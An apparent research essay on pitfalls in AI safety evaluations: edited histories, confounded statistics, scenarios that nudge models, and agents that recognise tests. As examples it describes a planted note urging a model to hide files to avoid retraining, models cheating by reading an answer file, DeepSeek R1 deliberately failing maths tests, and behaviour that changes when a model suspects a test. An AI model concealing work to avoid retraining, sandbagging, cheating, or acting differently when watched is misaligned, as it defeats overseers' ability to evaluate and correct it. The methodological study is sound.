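Changing only the text a model sees can have a very large effect on its behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with repeated social dilemmas, in which players choose between cooperating and exploiting each other. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. This is good evidence that the history shown to the model controlled its behaviour, but not that the model would ever have reached such a history by playing.

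An automatic check can catch some impossible combinations by comparing each claim in the edited history with the restored files and databases before the branch runs. Comparing the copies with each other would not help, because they all contain the same contradiction. Similarly, copies restored without the position of their random stream agreed with each other but not with the live run.

### Scenarios that supply the motive

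A scenario's designer can build in the cause that the investigator later finds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a statistical example from their work on ActBench, a collection of agent-safety tests. They asked which channel delivered the harmful content that led agents to act unsafely. Responses from online services accounted for 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but they also carried the content in 84.6% of the tasks the researchers had labelled, so the first figure alone is not evidence that agents treat such responses less safely. After the researchers adjusted for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local sources, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are compatible with no difference, or with a considerable one in either direction.

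A subtler problem arises when the scenario suggests the behaviour. In a March 2026 companion post to the work on model incrimination, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh draw on more than 20 environments they built and revised. They recommend scenarios in which the cause is uncertain, the behaviour is surprising, the user's wishes are clear, nothing nudges the model towards the behaviour, and the events are plausible.

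One of Kroiz and Singh's own scenarios fails because it nudges the model. The model has to describe every file in a folder, and one file contains a note from an earlier copy of the model. The earlier copy warns that reporting certain files will lead to retraining and tells the model to leave the note out. Because the note supplies both the omission and a reason for it, a model that complies may want to avoid retraining, or it may be following the only advice it received. The scenario with the swapped maths questions, which Kroiz and Singh present as an example of clear instructions, has nearly the same fault. Its note contains no request for concealment, but it does give the model a reason to protect the note's author.

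The secret-number game is unrealistic. Its code contains the path to the answer file, which a competent tester would be unlikely to allow, so a model may assume the path is part of the puzzle. A model does often read the answer file in this game, but that doesn't show it would cheat on an ordinary task.

The investigator can test a suspected nudge by removing it and measuring the behaviour again, and can test realism by making the leak more believable, for example by leaving the answer in an old log file. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the contrivance. But the edit may also have removed the agent's reason to act on a real motive, as the dispute over deliberately failed maths tests showed. Reproducing the behaviour in the original scenario, however many times, provides no evidence about either possibility.

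We also can't use scenarios chosen this way to estimate how common a behaviour is. Kroiz and Singh look for puzzling cases and change the design or the model until the behaviour appears. They studied DeepSeek R1 because it failed deliberately at a uniquely high rate among open-source models. They also report that current models are generally not misaligned enough to behave this way consistently without some contrivance. They plan to study coding tasks next, where models already cheat and deceive in realistic settings.

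### Agents that recognise a test

Kroiz and Singh's standard of realism includes that the model should show no sign of knowing that it is in a test. Recognition can be a cause of behaviour like any other. Suppose a language model drives the warehouse robot and notices, in 60% of simulated runs, that the shelves are suspiciously empty. It then drives fast only 10% of the time, and otherwise 50% of the time:

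```
fast driving in the simulator:   0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26
collisions in the simulator:     0.8 × 0.3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06
collisions in the warehouse:     0.8 × 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.12
```

The simulator makes the robot look twice as safe as it is. An analyst might also credit a new safety instruction with an improvement that the suspicious shelves caused.

If the model behaves differently in runs where it mentions a test, that doesn't establish that recognising the test changed its behaviour. When the model happens to reason at length, it may be more likely both to notice the shelves and to slow down. Gemini 3.1 Pro often suspected a test when it interfered with the AI experiment, but this doesn't show whether the suspicion affected what it did. The model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

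To check whether recognizing the test affected the model's behavior, the analyst can stock the shelves or add an equally noticeable detail that has nothing to do with testing. The analyst can also resample the reasoning without the suspicion, or weaken the corresponding pattern in the model's activations. Telling the model that the situation is real works less well, because the statement may itself arouse suspicion.

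Which conclusions hold depends on whether recognising a simulation makes failures more or less likely. If recognition only makes the robot more careful, the simulated collision rate is a lower limit on the real one, and a failure seen in the simulator is likely to happen outside it too. In the secret-number game, a model that recognises a test may instead cheat more because it treats finding the file as the point of the exercise, which would make the simulated cheating rate too high.

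The analyst can edit only the clues they have thought of, so the last check has to take place outside the simulator. Counting collisions there would be slow and dangerous. By the usual standards, distinguishing a collision rate of 6% from one of 12% takes about 390 runs in each setting. Distinguishing a robot that drives fast in the short aisle 26% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time takes about 60 runs in each setting, and no worker needs to be in the aisle if the robot behaves the same way without one.
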